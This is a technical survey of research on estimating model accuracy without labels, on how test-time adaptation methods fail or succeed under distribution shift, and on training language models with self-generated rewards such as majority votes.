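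### When the line disappears

The theory for a simple case shows why accuracies can fall on a line. Suppose two equally common classes follow bell curves in many dimensions, with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy

Φ( θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

If the shift multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², the quantity in brackets is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, so all the accuracies lie on a line with slope α/γ and intercept 0. For example, doubling the spread of each class gives a slope of 0.5, so 97.7% on the source becomes 84.1% on the target, and 84.1% becomes 69.1%. If the shift changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance, two classifiers with equal source accuracy can have different target accuracies, so the points no longer all lie on one line.

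Adding noise to the small photographs of CIFAR-10 has this effect because the noise spreads the data equally in all directions, while the original images vary more in some directions than in others. The fit is also poor on the tissue images of Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs of iWildCam. On shifts like these, models with 92% to 95% source accuracy can have target accuracy from 10% to 50%. For Camelyon17, R², which is 1 when all points lie on the line, was 0.33 for accuracy and 0.15 for agreement.

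Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a developer can see when the agreements scatter widely around their line and discard the estimate. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter give some theoretical support for this check in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025). In the setting they study, the more the accuracies scatter around their line, the more the agreements must scatter around theirs.

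Outside that setting, a tight agreement line does not guarantee an accurate estimate. If every candidate for Colored MNIST relies on colour, the models agree almost as often on the target as on the source. The agreement line then implies almost no loss of accuracy, so this method also misses the actual loss. Like ranking by agreement with an ensemble, it needs candidates that make different mistakes on the target.

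The 2022 work found the agreement pattern only in neural networks, but the 2025 theory shows that it can also arise in linear classifiers trained from random starting weights. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Mehra, Saxena and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to fine-tuned foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, then trained further for a particular task. These models also lay on a common agreement line, although they might be expected to share too many mistakes.

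### Adaptation can restore the line

Kim and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods on nine benchmarks with more than 30 network architectures. Adaptation usually made the linear fit much tighter. On Camelyon17, Tent raised R² to 0.97 for both accuracy and agreement. On iWildCam, adaptation raised R² from 0.31 to 0.79 for accuracy and from 0.16 to 0.67 for agreement.

The networks' internal features may explain why. For noisy CIFAR-10 images, the cosine similarity between each class's average features in the source and the target (1 means identical directions) was 0.69 without adaptation and 0.99 after recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics. The similarity of the covariances rose from 0.75 to 0.97. Adaptation had turned a complicated shift into something close to a change of scale, for which the theory predicts a line. The predicted slope, α/γ, was 0.75, and the measured slope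 was 0.76.

The table shows the true error of the models and the average error of three estimates, all in percentage points.

| Target and adaptation | True error | Average confidence | ATC | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, none | 31.4 | 17.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR10-C, Tent | 15.4 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet-C, none | 80.4 | 17.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet-C, recomputed statistics | 69.1 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
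| ImageNet-C, ETA | 56.6 | 34.4 | 10.2 | 3.7 |
| Camelyon17, none | 34.1 | 21.7 | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Camelyon17, Tent | 14.4 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| iWildCam, none | 50.3 | 23.9 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| iWildCam, Tent | 47.4 | 28.0 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

ALine-D improved greatly on CIFAR10-C and Camelyon17 but not on iWildCam. On ImageNet-C, average confidence beat it after the statistics were recomputed. A tighter line also does not mean a better model. On ImageNet images with one type of noise, the line was nearly perfect after adaptation, but target accuracy was still about 40 points below source accuracy.

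The effect is strongest in networks with batch normalisation. Applying SAR to vision transformers tightened the line less consistently. T3A, which adapts only the final classifier, left R² at 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on the noisy CIFAR-10 images. The method also needs labelled source data, although 5% of the original amount gave nearly the same results.

### Choosing adaptation settings from the line

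Versions of a model adapted by the same method with different settings also tended to lie on one line. If that line slopes upwards, the version with the highest source accuracy also has the highest target accuracy, so the developer can choose settings by validating on source data. Kim and colleagues tried this with Tent, varying the learning rate, batch size, number of updates and other settings one at a time. The table, calculated from their results for each setting, shows how many points of target accuracy were lost on average by choosing this way instead of using the best available setting.

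| Selection rule | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy after adaptation | 0.4 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| InfoMax | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 23.5 |
| MixVal | 4.2 | 8.8 | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Entropy | 2.7 | 16.4 | 11.9 | 32.3 |

Source accuracy was the only rule that avoided a large average loss on all four datasets. It did worst when choosing the learning rate on ImageNet-C, where it lost 9.7 points. Models adapted with very small learning rates did not lie on the line there. They probably changed too little to lose source accuracy or to gain much on the target.

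Each adaptation method has its own line, so comparing methods by source accuracy alone would be unreliable. Kim and colleagues instead chose the best settings within each of five methods, then compared ALine's estimates of their target accuracy. This ranked the methods correctly on CIFAR10-C.

### A foundation model as a reference

Estimates that rely on a single model's own confidence cannot detect an error that the model makes confidently. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in a second opinion from a vision-language model such as CLIP. Their method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), works like this:

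1. Run both models on the unlabelled target images.
2. Rescale CLIP's probabilities, which are usually too even, with a single constant that brings them as close as possible to the base model's probabilities.
3. For each image, average the two predictions, giving more weight to the more confident model.
4. Score the image by how well the base model's prediction p_b matches the fused prediction p*, using Σ_k p_b(k) p*(k).
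5. Choose a threshold on source data and count the target images above it, as in ATC.

Suppose the base model predicts (0.9, 0.1). If CLIP predicts (0.8, 0.2), the score is 0.78. If CLIP predicts (0.2, 0.8), the score falls to 0.56, even though the base model is just as confident. With a threshold between the two scores, the base model's prediction counts as an error only in the second case.

FRAP's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points over 18 combinations of dataset and shift, compared with 6.7 for the best earlier method and 8.5 for ATC. FRAP was the most accurate method on six of the 18. On new versions of CIFAR-10, it was off by 2.1 points, while ATC using confidence was off by 12.0. On handwritten digits, it was off by 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence.

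FRAP assumes that the reference model can recognise the target classes and makes different mistakes from the base model. It is less clear how much CLIP's predictions help. When Li and colleagues replaced them with random predictions, the average error rose only to 8.1 points, slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's predictions as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so the source-based threshold seems to account for much of FRAP's performance.

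### Ranking six chest X-ray models

A hospital may also have several foundation models to choose from. Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026), in *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, ranked six of them on pneumonia detection. Their score does not estimate accuracy, but it tests whether the patients that a model groups together really belong to the same class:

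1. Sort the target images by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into equal groups.
2. Label everyone in a group healthy, add source images of patients with pneumonia, and train a simple classifier on the mixture.
3. Label the same group as having pneumonia, add healthy source images, and train another classifier.
4. Test both classifiers on held-out source images. If nearly everyone in the group is healthy, the classifier from step 2 should do much better. If the group is mixed, the two should do about equally well.
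5. Combine the sizes of these differences into one score, giving most weight to the groups with the highest and lowest probabilities.

The method assumes that the features separating sick from healthy patients are the same at both hospitals. In each mixture, one class comes entirely from the target and the other entirely from the source, so the method could go wrong if the classifiers learn to tell the hospitals apart.

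The target was PadChest, which was not in the pretraining data of any of the six models. When the researchers trained a small classifier on top of each model, the score's rank correlation with true performance was 0.943 for each of three source datasets. With six models, 0.943 means that two adjacent models are in the wrong order. Ranking by performance on held-out source data gave correlations of 1.000, 0.943 and 0.829, so the label-free score was worse for one source, equal for another and better for the third.

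The label-free score's advantage was clearer when few source images were available for testing. With 100 images from the NIH collection, the average correlation was 0.91 for the label-free score and 0.75 for source performance. However, the researchers kept the full training sets, whereas a hospital with few labels would also have few for training. They also used target labels to give the target sample the same share of pneumonia cases as the source, which removed the change in prevalence that a real hospital would face.

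### Learned evaluators

Developers can train an accuracy estimator on past cases instead of designing one by hand. Pham, Huynh and colleagues did this in *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) for image classifiers and for language models that turn questions into database queries. They generated about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million queries with known answers and many kinds of shift, then measured the accuracy of a pool of reference models on different samples.

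MetaEvaluator describes each shift by three measures of distance between a model's features on its training data and on the new data. A small neural network learns to predict accuracy from these distances and a short list of numbers describing the model under test. For a new model, the developer fits only this list, using labelled samples from the generated collection, and then applies the network to the unlabelled target.

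The average error was 3.7 points for database queries and 3.8 for images, compared with about 17.5 for ATC. A simple lookup, which averaged the model's accuracy on the most similar labelled samples, had an error of about 10 points. Much of the improvement over ATC may therefore come from having labelled examples of other shifts, which ATC does not use.

MetaEvaluator assumes that distance and accuracy have the same relation on the new target as in the generated data. Garg and colleagues had already found that a learned relation can fail to hold on new data. They used labelled shifts within the familiar subgroups of Living-17 to fit a line that predicts changes in accuracy from changes in confidence. On new subgroups, the line reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 points without using any labelled target data.

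## How test-time adaptation fails when its settings cannot be checked

A model that adapts during use changes with every batch, so its accuracy depends on its settings and on the inputs it has already processed. Papers that propose adaptation methods usually list the settings without saying how they were chosen. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024), Cygert, Sójka and colleagues chose settings without target labels and measured how much of the benefit of adaptation remained.

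### One experiment, seven selection rules

They tested Tent, EATA, SAR, AdaContrast, MEMO, LAME and a version of RMT that needs no source data on five image datasets, with images arriving in batches of ten. CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C contain photographs with artificial corruptions. In DomainNet-126, the shift is from photographs to clip art, sketches and paintings. ImageNet-R contains artworks and other renditions of familiar objects, and ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way as the originals.

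LAME needs no tuning. For each of the other methods, the researchers tried four learning rates, the largest 64 times the smallest, each with and without momentum (which carries part of one update over into the next). EATA and SAR have extra settings of their own, so they got eight further combinations. The researchers chose among the combinations in seven ways:

- source accuracy, measured on labelled source images after the model had finished adapting;
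- the settings that had worked best on another dataset whose labels were available;
- the lowest entropy over the stream;
- consistency, meaning similar predictions for altered copies of the same image;
- soft neighbourhood density, the clustering score;
- accuracy on 100 randomly chosen target images with labels;
- oracle selection.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is an average over the five datasets and the six methods that need tuning, calculated from the published results.

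| Selection rule | Tent on CIFAR100-C | EATA on ImageNet-C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 53.55 | 17.97 | 44.2 |
| Source accuracy | 59.93 | 28.87 | 47.8 |
| Settings from another dataset | 59.56 | 14.60 | 47.6 |
| Soft neighbourhood density | 40.78 | 19.34 | 46.0 |
| Consistency | 59.56 | 23.39 | 41.8 |
| Entropy | 5.32 | 1.96 | 33.0 |
| 100 target labels | 59.17 | 32.25 | 48.8 |
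| Oracle | 60.16 | 35.98 | 49.5 |

Choosing settings by lowest entropy failed badly for Tent, EATA and SAR, because these methods minimise entropy themselves and their collapsed versions had the lowest entropy of all. For AdaContrast, MEMO and RMT, choosing by entropy lost only 1.6 to 3.0 points on average. AdaContrast failed instead under the consistency rule, with an average of 20.7%, probably because its training rewards similar features for altered copies of the same input.

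Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest choosing settings by a score that the method does not train on, using consistency for the entropy methods and soft neighbourhood density for the others. This usually came within a few points of the oracle, but it lost 12.6 points for EATA on ImageNet-C. The researchers drew this rule from the same results they report for it, so it still needs testing on new datasets.

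Even with oracle selection, which picks the best settings available, only AdaContrast beat the unadapted model on DomainNet-126. The other six methods scored 0.3 to 2.5 points below it. A bad selection rule could lower scores much further. Tent scored 52.2% with oracle selection but 8.2% with settings chosen by entropy.

### Why the ranking of methods changes

With oracle selection, EATA ranked second in average accuracy (50.9%) and Tent ranked sixth (48.3%). With settings from another dataset, Tent ranked third (48.0%) and EATA fifth (46.2%). Tent also beat EATA when the settings were chosen by entropy, consistency or soft neighbourhood density.

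EATA can reach a higher accuracy than Tent, but its median accuracy across settings is lower. On ImageNet-C, EATA's best combination of settings scored 36.0% and Tent's scored 31.4%, while their median combinations scored 18.7% and 28.8%. EATA also had twice as many combinations. Extra combinations can only raise the oracle's result, but they give a label-free rule more opportunities to choose badly.

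MEMO was the most stable method. Its average accuracy stayed between 47.3% and 48.5% under the five rules that use no target labels, and the oracle reached only 48.9%. MEMO resets after each image, so a bad update can spoil only one prediction. But it took more than six hours on CIFAR100-C, compared with eight minutes for Tent. Some of the alterations MEMO applies to its copies of each image resemble the corruptions in CIFAR100-C and ImageNet-C, which may have helped it on those datasets.

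### What 100 target labels achieved

Choosing settings by accuracy on 100 labelled target images came within one point of the oracle in 20 of the 30 combinations of method and dataset. The largest loss was 3.7 points, for EATA on ImageNet-C.

A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish a model with 60% accuracy from one with 59%, because the standard error of each measurement is about five points. But it is easily large enough to identify a model with 5% accuracy, and most of the benefit comes from avoiding such models.

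Selecting with the 100 labels led to a better model than selecting by source accuracy in 16 of the 30 cases, so the advantage was less consistent than it appears from the averages. None of those 16 cases was on ImageNetV2, where adaptation changed accuracy so little that the differences measured on the sample were mostly noise. On that dataset, the models selected with the labels for Tent, EATA, SAR and RMT were all slightly worse than the unadapted model.

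### What time adds

Ordinary model selection compares models that have stopped changing, but a model that adapts at test time keeps changing. To measure the effect of this, Cygert and colleagues repeated two of the streams ten times in a row. The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR100-C, where the unadapted model scores 53.55% regardless of stream length.

| Method | Settings from another dataset, one pass | Settings from another dataset, ten passes | Oracle, one pass | Oracle, ten passes |
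|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 59.56 | 28.68 | 60.16 | 60.36 |
| EATA | 61.86 | 62.17 | 62.44 | 62.47 |
| SAR | 45.65 | 46.98 | 60.01 | 54.59 |
| AdaContrast | 63.70 | 49.45 | 64.43 | 49.45 |
| RMT | 60.04 | 31.53 | 60.33 | 60.81 |

Tent and RMT still had good settings on the long stream, but these were no longer the settings recommended by a shorter test on another dataset. AdaContrast, the best method on a single pass, did worse than the unadapted model even with oracle selection. The median combination of settings for Tent dropped from 54.5% to 13.9%.

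A short test can miss such failures because small errors have not had time to accumulate. Collapse may also depend on chance. If a setting had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a collapse at each batch, it would run for 1,000 batches without collapsing about 90% of the time, but for 10,000 batches only about 37% of the time.

Selection by source accuracy matched the oracle for Tent on the long stream, at 60.36%. However, the researchers measured source accuracy after the stream had ended, when any collapse had already happened and a hospital would have issued all its diagnoses. To use this rule during deployment, the hospital would have to run several versions side by side and keep testing each on source images.

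The best settings can also change during adaptation. When SAR's settings on ImageNet-R were chosen by consistency, the rule initially picked the best version. That version's accuracy then declined steadily, and the rule switched to a better one only around the 1,100th of 3,000 batches. Cygert and colleagues do not report how well choosing settings with 100 labels worked on the repeated streams, but labels collected early in a stream could not reveal a later collapse.

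### Choosing the best version for each batch

Even target labels do not solve the problem if the developer uses them one batch at a time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* using TTAB, a benchmark that covers about ten adaptation methods. They describe three pitfalls: settings matter greatly and are hard to choose, the benefit depends on the source model, and no method handles every common kind of shift.

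To study the first pitfall, they varied the learning rate and the number of updates per batch on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Bad combinations lowered accuracy by up to 59.2 points for Tent and 64.4 points for SHOT. More updates did not reliably raise or lower accuracy. In one series, extra updates raised SHOT's accuracy from 69.2% to 70.9%, and still more reduced it to 68.4%.

In the next experiment, SHOT had access to an oracle. SHOT updated the model up to 50 times on each batch, and the oracle used the true labels to pick the version with the highest accuracy on that batch. SHOT then started the next batch from that version. Accuracy improved over the first several batches and then fell quickly. The version that is most accurate on one batch may have fitted the peculiarities of that batch, and its changes carry over to every later batch.

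Oracle results for a stream therefore depend on whether the oracle compares settings over complete runs or one batch at a time. Cygert and colleagues compared complete runs, so their oracle accounted for later damage. An oracle based only on the current batch can do worse than a fixed, cautious setting.

### Resets

Resetting to the source model after every batch prevents errors from accumulating. Zhao and colleagues ran MEMO with and without these resets on four datasets. The unadapted model had an average error of 34.0%. MEMO reduced it to 31.5% with resets but raised it to 66.6% without them. In both cases, the researchers used target labels to choose the settings.

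Resets can also throw away useful learning. On ImageNet-C, Tent had an error of 70.3% when it was reset for each batch and 61.9% when it kept its changes between batches. For SAR, the figures were 70.6% and 59.1%.

Ori Press and colleagues proposed RDumb in 2023. It adapts the model as usual but restores the source weights at fixed intervals. In their tests on very long streams of gradually changing corruptions, nearly all the earlier methods eventually did worse than the unadapted model. RDumb matched or beat those methods, although it cannot detect when something has gone wrong.

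The reset interval is another setting that must be chosen without labels. If a model collapses after about 2,000 batches, resetting every 1,000 batches prevents the collapse, but resetting every 5,000 leaves the model collapsed 60% of the time. Resetting every ten batches is safe but gives the model little time to learn. SAR instead resets the model when entropy falls below a threshold, which can also be wrong.

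### Correlated classes and small batches

Most benchmarks shuffle their images, but in real use similar inputs often arrive together. A wildlife camera may photograph the same herd for an hour, and a clinic may see its cancer patients on one day of the week.

Zhao and colleagues evaluated test-time adaptation on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images, sorted so that each stretch of the stream contained few classes. The unadapted model had an error of 7.8%. Recomputing the batch statistics raised it to 77.8%, and Tent raised it to 76.3%. With much weaker sorting, the error was 6.5% without adaptation, 18.2% with recomputed statistics and 16.2% with Tent. The researchers had already used target labels to tune Tent, so better settings would not have prevented its failure.

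MEMO with resets had an error of 0.1% on the strongly sorted stream, which looks suspiciously low. The oracle was probably responsible for much of this, because it could choose the number of updates separately for each batch. If nearly all the images in a batch show dogs, a model that has collapsed into predicting "dog" for every image is right about nearly all of them, and the oracle selects that version.

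Batch size also affects how badly a selection rule can fail. When Cygert and colleagues used entropy to choose Tent's settings on CIFAR100-C, accuracy was 5.3% with batches of 10, 25.9% with 32, 57.9% with 64 and 66.1% with 128. With oracle selection, it rose only from 60.2% to 67.6%. Larger batches give better estimates of the statistics. They also give Tent fewer chances to collapse, because for the same number of images it makes about a thirteenth as many updates with batches of 128 as with batches of 10.

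A large batch does not prevent failure if it contains few classes. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Mohammad, Behera and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to adapt CLIP's predictions to a whole batch. TransCLIP, which relies heavily on how the images in a batch cluster, averaged 70.3% when all classes were present, against 65.2% for unadapted CLIP. It averaged 38.9% with 64 images from at most four classes, and 56.5% with 1,000 images from 5 to 25 classes, which is still well below unadapted CLIP. TransCLIP still did badly on batches with few classes when the researchers tuned its settings on similar labelled batches.

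### Which models and shifts benefit

The second TTAB pitfall is that the result of adaptation depends on the starting model. Zhao and colleagues saved checkpoints throughout source training and adapted each one. Checkpoints that were more accurate on the target before adaptation were also more accurate after it, and SHOT made some of the weakest ones worse. Training on heavily altered images made the unadapted model more robust, but adaptation then improved it less. Fully trained models that had also been trained on these images still had the best accuracy after adaptation.

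The same dependence appears in medical imaging. In *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?*, Mahdizadeh, Azadi Moghadam and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare a three-dimensional CT scan with text descriptions of abnormalities. They measured the chance that a model gives a higher score to a scan with an abnormality than to one without it. Random guessing would give 0.5. Without adaptation, one model, CT-CLIP, reached 0.713 on scans from its own source collection but only 0.499 on scans from elsewhere, so its predictions on the new scans contained almost no information for adaptation to build on. Changing the base model affected the results more than any choice of adaptation objective did.

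Input processing can do similar damage before adaptation starts. Reducing each scan from 240 slices to 40 lowered CT-CLIP's score on its own source collection from 0.713 to 0.588. Mahdizadeh and colleagues also found that entropy minimisation does not suit the task, because one scan can show several abnormalities and minimising entropy across all of them pushes the model towards a single answer. Their method first estimates how many abnormalities are present and tries to preserve that number. It gave the most consistent improvements where the base model could already tell sick patients from healthy ones.

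TTAB's third pitfall is that a method may work on one kind of shift and fail on another. On Colored MNIST, the model relies on colour, which is misleading in the test data, and making its predictions more confident does not correct this. The unadapted model's error was 85.6%. Tent reduced it to 84.3% and SHOT raised it to 89.7%. The best method, test-time training without resets, still had an error of 67.1%, which is worse than random guessing between the two classes.

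On CIFAR10.1, a set of new photographs similar to the originals, the error was 12.8% without adaptation. Recomputing the statistics raised it to 19.0% and Tent raised it to 17.9%, while MEMO with resets lowered it to 10.8%. But on the drawings and photographs of PACS, recomputing the statistics cut the error from 39.5% to 27.6%, and SHOT cut it to 17.8%.

### Average gains and individual losses

Newer studies confirm that the average benefit can be large. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested three methods on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C (15 corruptions at five severity levels each). They used 10,000 images per condition in batches of 200, and started each condition with a fresh copy of the source model.

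Tent raised average accuracy by 13.3 points, and recomputing the batch statistics alone raised it by 12.2 points. At the highest severity, Tent's accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted model. On the hardest condition, severe impulse noise, Tent raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%.

Each method reduced accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions, all of them mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus where the unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small, such as 1.1 points for Tent under the mildest change in brightness. A developer whose target differs only slightly from the source therefore has little to gain from these methods and could lose some accuracy.

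The third method, a reimplementation of EATA, differed from recomputed statistics by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that its filter for unreliable predictions left it with few images to learn from. But the main cause may be a second filter, which skips an image if its prediction is too similar to the running average of earlier ones. The researchers set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.05. If the average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 0.32 to it, so the filter would reject almost every image. Without labels, a developer might not notice that a setting had disabled most of the method.

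Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a continual stream of 256 batches with six severe corruptions and no resets, and found no collapse. When Gaussian noise returned after 160 batches of other corruptions, Tent's accuracy was 76.4%, up from 74.4% the first time. This shows that continual adaptation can be stable, but the stream was short. A single pass through CIFAR100-C in batches of ten takes about 15,000 batches, and Cygert and colleagues' repeated stream was ten times longer.

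*A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 test-time adaptation methods on outlining organs and tumours in seven types of medical image. It used the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions match exactly and 0 when they do not overlap. It grouped the methods by whether they change the images, the model's internal features or its outputs, or use prior knowledge such as the typical shape of an organ. Each of the four groups did better on average than the unadapted model, but some methods did worse than it on particular tasks.

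The most dependable method replaces the low-frequency part of each image, which carries its overall appearance. It raised the Dice score by 0.118 on average. On thyroid ultrasound images, the gain was about 0.35, from an unadapted score of 0.48. The adapted model would then score higher than the original model did on held-out source images (0.72), so the target images may be easier to outline than the source images once their appearance is corrected.

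### When predictions have to arrive on time

Most benchmarks release the next batch only after a method has finished adapting, but a camera or a robot may not be able to wait. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine methods on ImageNet-C under 16 time limits for each of 15 corruptions, giving 240 comparisons. CMF, the method that usually won without a time limit, won only 29 of them and did worse than the unadapted model in 79.

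In one scenario, batches arrive about as fast as the unadapted model can process them, and any batch that arrives while the model is busy is lost. The share of all images classified correctly is then

share of batches processed × accuracy on those batches.

| Method | Time per batch (milliseconds) | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 39 | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
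| Recomputed statistics | 41 | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97 | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| ETA | 98 | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| CMF | 160 | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| SAR | 195 | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

CMF was the most accurate method on the batches it processed, but it missed three quarters of all batches. When batches arrived at a quarter of the speed, the ranking of methods was almost the same as without a time limit.

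Another scenario gave each method a fixed total of extra computing time, after which it had to stop adapting and keep the model it had at that point. With one extra second, most methods that update weights stopped within about 20 batches. Five of the six then scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes, because their running statistics came from too few images to be usable. SHOT kept the source statistics and scored 32.2%. A developer who wants to turn adaptation off therefore needs to restore the source model, because stopping the updates can leave a broken model in place.

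Sreeram and colleagues used each method's default settings, and different settings or hardware could change the methods' ranking. But changing the learning rate would not give SAR time to process the batches it misses.

### Hostile inputs

Adaptation also creates a security risk. An ordinary model classifies each input separately, so a hostile user who submits a manipulated image normally affects only that image's prediction. When a model adapts to a batch, the manipulated image can also affect the predictions for the other images in the batch.

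When a model recomputes its normalisation statistics from each test batch, one malicious image can change its predictions for the others. Suppose that nine honest images have an average value of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in some channel. The model normalises one of them, with a value of 8, to (8 − 6)/1 = 2. Adding a malicious tenth image with a value of 16 raises the average to 7 and the standard deviation to about 3.1. The model now normalises the same honest image to about 0.3 and may classify it differently. The person who submitted the honest image has no way of knowing what else was in the batch.

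If the method also updates weights, a hostile input can affect predictions on later batches. Entropy filters give limited protection because a hostile input can produce a confident prediction. Checking accuracy on source data may not reveal the problem if the manipulation changes only a few kinds of prediction.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping different users' inputs in separate batches, limiting how much one batch can change the statistics, and restoring the source model often. Methods such as MEMO, which adapt to each input alone and then reset the model, prevent one user's input from affecting another's predictions. Layer normalisation stops inputs from affecting each other through batch statistics, but not through shared weight updates.

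### Where the settings matter less

Test-time adaptation can still work without target labels. In Cygert and colleagues' main experiment, choosing models by source accuracy never led to a collapsed one. The worst choice, for SAR on DomainNet-126, was five points below the unadapted model, whereas choosing by entropy could give a model almost 50 points below it. A model that gives the same few answers to every target image usually does so on source images too, which lowers its source accuracy.

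Source accuracy is less good at picking the best of the settings that work. Selecting by it lost 7.1 points for EATA on ImageNet-C, probably because it favours settings that change the model least. But with AdaContrast it came very close to the oracle on all five datasets, at least on a single pass. The method also requires labelled source images, which may not be available.

Some methods tolerate a range of settings. One is JPTA, by Mohammad and colleagues, which adjusts CLIP's class descriptions to fit the images in a batch when the evidence looks reliable. They tested 20 random variations of its main weights, each between half and twice the normal value, on ten datasets with three mixtures of classes each. Average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the mixture, and the worst variation lost 1.33 points on average across the datasets.

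JPTA is easier to tune because it leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged and, in these tests, started afresh with every batch, so errors could not build up over time. The tests also varied its settings over a much narrower range than the 64-fold range of learning rates in Cygert and colleagues' experiment, and left others fixed, including the thresholds that determine how far to trust a batch. Results on some datasets, especially the satellite images of EuroSAT, varied more than the averages. Within those limits, a developer who got JPTA's weights wrong by a factor of two would still have kept most of its gain of about 17 points over unadapted CLIP on batches with at most four classes.

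## Language models trained without correct answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model at mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those whose final answer matches the correct one, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. When correct answers are unavailable, most methods base the reward on the model's own answers, much as self-training on pseudo-labels uses a classifier's own predictions.

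### Three signals that need no answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use a majority vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains the model on the same questions that it has to answer:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to each question.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
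4. The developer updates the model on 32 of the solutions and repeats the process with the new model.

Another option is to reward confidence directly. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) lowers the entropy of the model's token predictions, as Tent does for class predictions, and reports gains on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from mathematics models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions.

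A third signal is the incoming text itself. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, train the model to predict the users' questions better. They minimise perplexity,

P(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) ),

where x_1 to x_T are the tokens of the question. A model that gives every token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. The method assumes that an update which makes the question x more probable also makes its correct answer y more probable. For a small learning rate η, one update changes log p(y|x) by about

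η · ∇log p(x) · ∇log p(y|x),

so the two gradients must point in broadly the same direction. They did in 98.75% of 400 batches for Llama 3.1 8B, though this check itself required reference answers. The researchers report gains of at least 20% over the original models on specialised subjects, and found that minimising entropy could make models worse. Because the questions come from outside, the model cannot improve its score just by agreeing with itself.

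### When the majority is right and when it is wrong

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the majority reward does to a single question. If p is the probability of the majority answer and β is the strength of a penalty for changing the model, the best response to the reward is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Real updates increase the odds by less, but for illustration we can assume that each round doubles them.

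On one question, the model gives the right answer 50% of the time and two wrong answers 30% and 20% of the time. The right answer wins the vote, and its probability rises to 67% after one round, 80% after two and 97% after five. On another question, a wrong answer has 50% and the right one has 30%. The wrong answer rises to 97% in the same way, while the right one falls to 20% after one round, 12% after two and 2% after five. The reward rises equally on both questions, so it can't be used to detect the error on the second. Average accuracy rises from 40% towards 50%, the share of questions on which the first vote was right.

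He et al. saw this sharpening when they trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for confidence. On 22 problems, the model's top answer stayed right or stayed wrong. It changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

Training on many questions at once can raise accuracy above the limit set by the original model's majority vote, because what the model learns from one question may help with another. On the AMC benchmark of competition problems, the model trained by Zuo and colleagues reached an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of the original model's majority vote. In a study by He and colleagues, a model improved on other benchmarks after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong.

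Zuo's team offer another explanation, which they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the majority vote was at first right for only 37%, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Wrong solutions varied so much that most of them also differed from the pseudo-label, and so correctly received a reward of 0. However, a high share of correct rewards can be misleading. Suppose two of ten solutions share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. Seven of the ten rewards are then correct, but the only solutions rewarded are the two that share the wrong answer.

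### How large the gains are

The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after test-time reinforcement learning. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
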